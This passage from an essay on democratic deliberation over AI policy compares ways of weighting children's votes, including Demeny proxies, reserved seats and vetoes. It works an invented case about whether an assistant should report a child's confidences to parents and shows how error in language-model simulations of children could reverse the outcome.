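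The last objection hardly applies to a simulated deliberation, where no party is seeking votes, but the others do. Fractions fixed by age also don't match the "due weight" in Article 12, which depends on how well a child understands the particular matter. A 14-year-old who talks to chatbots every day may understand a question about their confidentiality better than her grandfather. Equal votes, with help to understand the question, are therefore the better default for anyone who has a view.

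The philosopher Philip Cook would replace the voting age with a test of basic literacy and independence. Children would show their independence by registering voluntarily and in private. Weinstock notes that many adults would fail the literacy test. A designer can drop it and keep the private session, so a child who wants to vote can do so where her parents can't hear.

### More weight for people with more at stake

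Weights could also depend on how much a decision affects someone. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, imagines friends choosing a film. Annie has nightmares for days after romantic comedies, so it seems fair to give her more say than the others. Young people will usually live with a political decision for longer, so Angell would give them the most voting power and reduce it gradually with age. A 12-year-old's vote would count for more than an adult's, whereas Rehfeld would count it as a seventh of an adult's.

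But remaining years are a poor measure of how much a person has at stake in a particular question. A rule based on life expectancy would give a woman in the last months of dementia almost no say over the care robot she depends on. To avoid this, the designer would have to estimate stakes separately for each question, and people would argue about the estimates as much as about the question.

### Parents who vote for their children

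In Demeny voting, parents cast votes on behalf of children who are too young to vote. It is named after the demographer Paul Demeny, who proposed it in 1986 as one of several measures for countries with low birth rates. French politicians had already come close to adopting a version in the 1920s. The German parliament rejected proposals in 2003 and 2008, and Hungary's governing party considered extra votes for mothers in 2011.

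Demeny wanted each parent to have an extra half vote per child. Kleinfeld and Sachs keep the half votes, which let parents disagree, but give a sole parent the whole vote. Parents could also ask for a separate ballot and vote differently for the child than for themselves. In *How to give children the vote*, Corak (2012) would give the whole proxy vote to the mother, or the custodial parent where appropriate, because Canada already pays money meant for children directly to mothers.

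Kleinfeld and Sachs make the best argument for Demeny voting. They think parents would plainly represent children better than a random voter would, which is hard to dispute for babies. They make this comparison because American children already count when seats in Congress are divided among the states, but they can't vote, so their numbers add to the power of other voters in their district.

It is less convincing for teenagers. *Give Young Adults the Vote* (Stephanopoulos, 2025) cites 2018 surveys in which 70% of Americans aged 13 to 17 wanted the government to do more to solve problems, compared with 53% of Generation X, which then included the typical parent. These figures compare generations, not parents with their own children. When a 2023 poll asked teenagers to compare themselves with their parents, 23% said they were more liberal and 14% more conservative, so most reported neither.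 But even a modest difference can change a close vote if most of the teenagers who differ from their parents lean the same way.

Stephanopoulos would give children's votes to the youngest adults instead. In a neighbourhood with 150 children and 100 voters aged 18 to 29, each of those voters would cast 2.5 votes. In a reply to critics, Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) object that this treats representation as a way to protect preferences, even for children too immature to have settled ones. They want parents to represent children's interests, even when parent and child disagree. Their view fits babies better, because a baby has interests but no political preferences, while a 15-year-old usually has both. The two sides are closer on teenagers than they seem, since Stephanopoulos would rather let children with coherent views vote for themselves, and Kleinfeld and Sachs don't insist on any particular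 voting age.

Fishkin (2025), in *It Takes a Village . . . but Let the Teenagers Vote*, rejects the comparison with a parent's other decisions. A mother who consents to her son's operation decides for him, but a voter helps decide for everyone and should choose what is best for the whole community. Being a parent therefore doesn't entitle her to a second vote. Kleinfeld and Sachs would answer that the second vote is her son's. Fishkin's objection is strongest on questions that don't particularly concern children, such as whether companies should publish their models' weights.

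### Reserved seats

If a designer draws 12 people at random from a population in which one person in nine is a teenager, the panel has about a one in four chance of including no teenagers. Reserving seats for them prevents this. Iris Marion Young's *Social Difference as a Political Resource* argues that explicitly including different social groups makes a just result more likely, because everyone's interests get attention and people in different positions know different things.

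Reserved seats can also change how much each person counts. As Baum points out, every American state has two senators regardless of population, which protects small states by giving their residents more representation per head. Similarly, a panel that reserves a third of its seats for children gives each child more representation if children are a fifth of the people with views. A designer who wants children heard but not overrepresented can give them a third of the seats during the discussion, then weight the final votes to match the population.

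Reserving a single seat for teenagers is a bad idea, because one 13-year-old would have to speak for all of them in front of 11 adults. Three teenagers drawn by lot from those willing to come would be better.

### A veto on matters that fall mainly on one group

In Belgium and Northern Ireland, communities that would otherwise lose every vote can block some decisions that threaten their vital interests. Angell similarly suggests that someone with a severe allergy to Italian food might have a right to veto it, however many friends want pizza. Children are always a minority too, and a veto could stop adults from imposing a classroom camera or a talking toy that most of the affected children don't want.

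It is hard to decide which matters should be subject to a veto. In 2015 a majority in Northern Ireland's assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but the largest unionist party blocked it with a veto designed to protect the two communities from each other. A veto also preserves the existing arrangement, which may be the harmful one. For example, children who want privacy might block a rule that would expose an abuser.

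A weaker version would avoid the worst of this by sending a proposal back for changes if most of the affected group objects, and requiring a larger majority the second time. Babies can't object, so an independent reviewer would have to hold this power for them. Simulated children shouldn't hold it, because an objection from a simulation wouldn't mean that any real child had objected.

### An invented case: what a child tells an assistant

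Suppose participants are voting on a rule that an AI assistant should tell parents what a child confides in it. The case and its figures are invented. Of 1,000 people, 700 are adults, and 60% of them support the rule. Support is 20% among the 100 people aged 12 to 17 and 40% among the 100 aged 6 to 11. The remaining 100 are under 6 and have no view. The rule needs at least 55% support to pass.

| Who votes | Votes for telling | Support | Adopted? | Children with no vote of their own |
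|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 420 of 700 | 60.0% | Yes | All 300 |
| Adults, with parents voting for all children as adults do | 600 of 1,000 | 60.0% | Yes | All 300 |
| The same, but parents are 75% for | 645 of 1,000 | 64.5% | Yes | All 300 |
| Everyone from age 12 | 440 of 800 | 55.0% | Yes, just | 200 |
| Rehfeld's fractions from age 12 | 430 of 750 | 57.3% | Yes | 200 |
| Everyone from age 6 | 480 of 900 | 53.3% | No | 100 |
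| The same, with half a vote at ages 6 to 11 | 460 of 850 | 54.1% | No | 100 |
| Everyone from age 6, with parents (75% for) voting for younger children | 555 of 1,000 | 55.5% | Yes | 100 |

The row for Rehfeld's fractions assumes that the teenagers are spread evenly over the six ages and that the mix of views is the same at each age, so the 100 teenagers have 50 votes in total.

Of the 200 children who have a view, 140 oppose telling. When parents vote on behalf of all the children and 75% of the parents favor telling, support rises to its highest level, so counting the children adds support for an option that most of those with a view oppose.

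The last row is a reasonable compromise, because everyone who has a view votes for themselves and parents speak only for the youngest. But the result depends on how the parents vote. If 60% of them favored telling, as adults in general do, support would be 54% and the rule would fail.

Reserved seats and vetoes would also defeat the rule. A panel of 30 with five seats for each of the two older groups of children would split 15 to 15 if its members voted like the groups they came from. A veto would block the rule if it could be used by a majority of the children who have a view.

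The wording of the motion also matters. When everyone from age six votes, 53.3% want the assistant to tell and 46.7% don't, so neither side reaches the 55% needed to pass a motion. The assistant therefore keeps secrets if the company puts telling to the vote, and tells if the company puts keeping secrets to the vote.

### How much simulation error reverses the decision

Now suppose the designer simulates the 200 older children instead of asking them, and a share *e* of the simulated children answer as adults do. Real children would cast 60 votes for telling. If all 200 answered like adults, they would cast 120. Overall support is therefore

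$$\frac{480 + 60e}{900}$$

Support for the rule reaches 55%, or 495 votes, at *e* = 0.25, when a quarter of the simulated children give adult-like answers. The rule then passes even though real children would have defeated it, and the list of participants still shows 200 children.

Halving the younger children's votes makes the result more fragile. Support starts closer to 55%, so 15% adult-like answers are enough to reverse the decision. A veto by a simple majority of the children is much less fragile and fails only when two-thirds of them answer like adults.

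An error of a quarter would reverse this decision, and it moves the children's support for telling by only 7.5 percentage points, from 30% to 37.5%. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had six language models play Korean adults and compared their answers with national surveys. On average the models missed the real figures by 23 to 31 percentage points, at least three times the error that would reverse this decision. All six were right less than half the time about which of two groups was more in favour. Such errors could also make the children look more opposed than they are, but over-competence makes a shift towards adult answers more likely.

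Turning a model's answers into votes can add another error. A common method runs each simulated person several times and counts their most frequent answer as their vote. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which simulates American voters, points out that a change in the share of runs giving an answer then has no effect until the share crosses one half, when the whole vote switches. Suppose every simulated child aged 6 to 11 says "tell" in 40% of runs. Under this method, these children cast no votes for telling instead of 40, and overall support falls from 53.3% to 48.9%. The designer can avoid this by adding up the probabilities, so that each of these children contributes 0.4 of a vote.

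### What to publish with the result

If the company announced only that the rule had failed with 53.3%, nobody could tell how much the result depended on how votes were counted. It should publish the result under each form of representation and each set of weights it considered. Here, readers would see that adults alone would have adopted the rule and that lowering the voting age to six defeated it.

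The company should also publish how large the simulation's error would have to be to change the decision, alongside the error it measured by testing the simulation on real children. If a 25% error would change the decision, the result is reasonably safe with a measured error of 10%, but too unreliable to report with one of 30%. If the company hasn't tested the simulation, it should say so.

Readers also need to know who had no voice. Here that includes the 100 youngest children and any of the 700 adults who couldn't follow the question even with help. The company should explain how it counted them, because leaving out the youngest children gives 480 of 900 in favour, or about 53%, while counting them as not in favour gives 480 of 1,000, or 48%.

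A company should choose the main counting rule before anyone sees the votes. Otherwise, if it wants to please parents, it could choose to start at age 12 because it likes the result, then find a principle to justify that choice.

### What to do when the rules disagree

If every reasonable rule gives the same answer, the designer doesn't need to worry about the weights. If the rules disagree, averaging their percentages doesn't help, because the average depends on which rules someone thought to include.

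It is better to ask why the rules disagree. The first three rows of the table count only what adults think, so their agreement is no reason to override the children. The other results all lie between 53% and 58%, so the decision is close and the children's exact views matter. Surveying a random sample of about 150 real children would usually estimate children's support to within seven or eight points. That isn't enough to settle a very close vote, but it would reveal whether a simulation was badly wrong.

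The designer can also split the question. Many teenagers might accept that the assistant should alert someone if a child's life is in danger, and many parents might accept not hearing about a crush. The younger children are twice as likely as the teenagers to favour telling, so the two groups may need different rules.

If the company has to act before anyone settles this, it should prefer the mistake that is easier to correct. It can later change a policy of keeping secrets, but it can't take back a secret that a parent has already heard. The company should therefore start with secrecy, with the same kind of exception for serious danger as Leo's tutor. The alert shouldn't always go to a parent, because a parent is sometimes the source of the danger.

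### When the deliberation seeks consensus

In some procedures, participants talk until they agree instead of voting. Baum notes that the rule for combining their views makes no difference when everyone really agrees. But requiring full agreement gives every participant a veto, and people differ in how well they can use it. A tired nine-year-old who wants to please will give in much sooner than a stubborn adult. Babies can't use a veto at all, so participants should have to respond to the statement of babies' interests before they can declare agreement.

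Silent participants are another problem. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, studied 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the share of groups that reached full agreement was 24% or 57%, depending on how Shao counted these silent members.

Shao then replayed the discussions with AI agents, each starting from a real participant's answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% reached full agreement, compared with 85% of their AI counterparts in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. The AI groups' agreement didn't depend on finding the right answer. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

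On a subjective task, Shao found the opposite problem: AI groups agreed too little. Flechtner's simulated citizens' assemblies also didn't converge the way real ones did. Agreement or disagreement among simulated participants is therefore weak evidence of whether real people would agree.

A designer who wants consensus should end with a private ballot on the final wording and count the groups separately. Suppose the participants in the invented case settle on alerting a parent whenever the assistant flags a child as at risk. If 90% of the adults, 70% of the younger children and 45% of the teenagers privately accept this, overall acceptance is 83%, but most teenagers reject it. The company should call a result a consensus only if a majority of each group accepts the wording, and it shouldn't count silence as acceptance.
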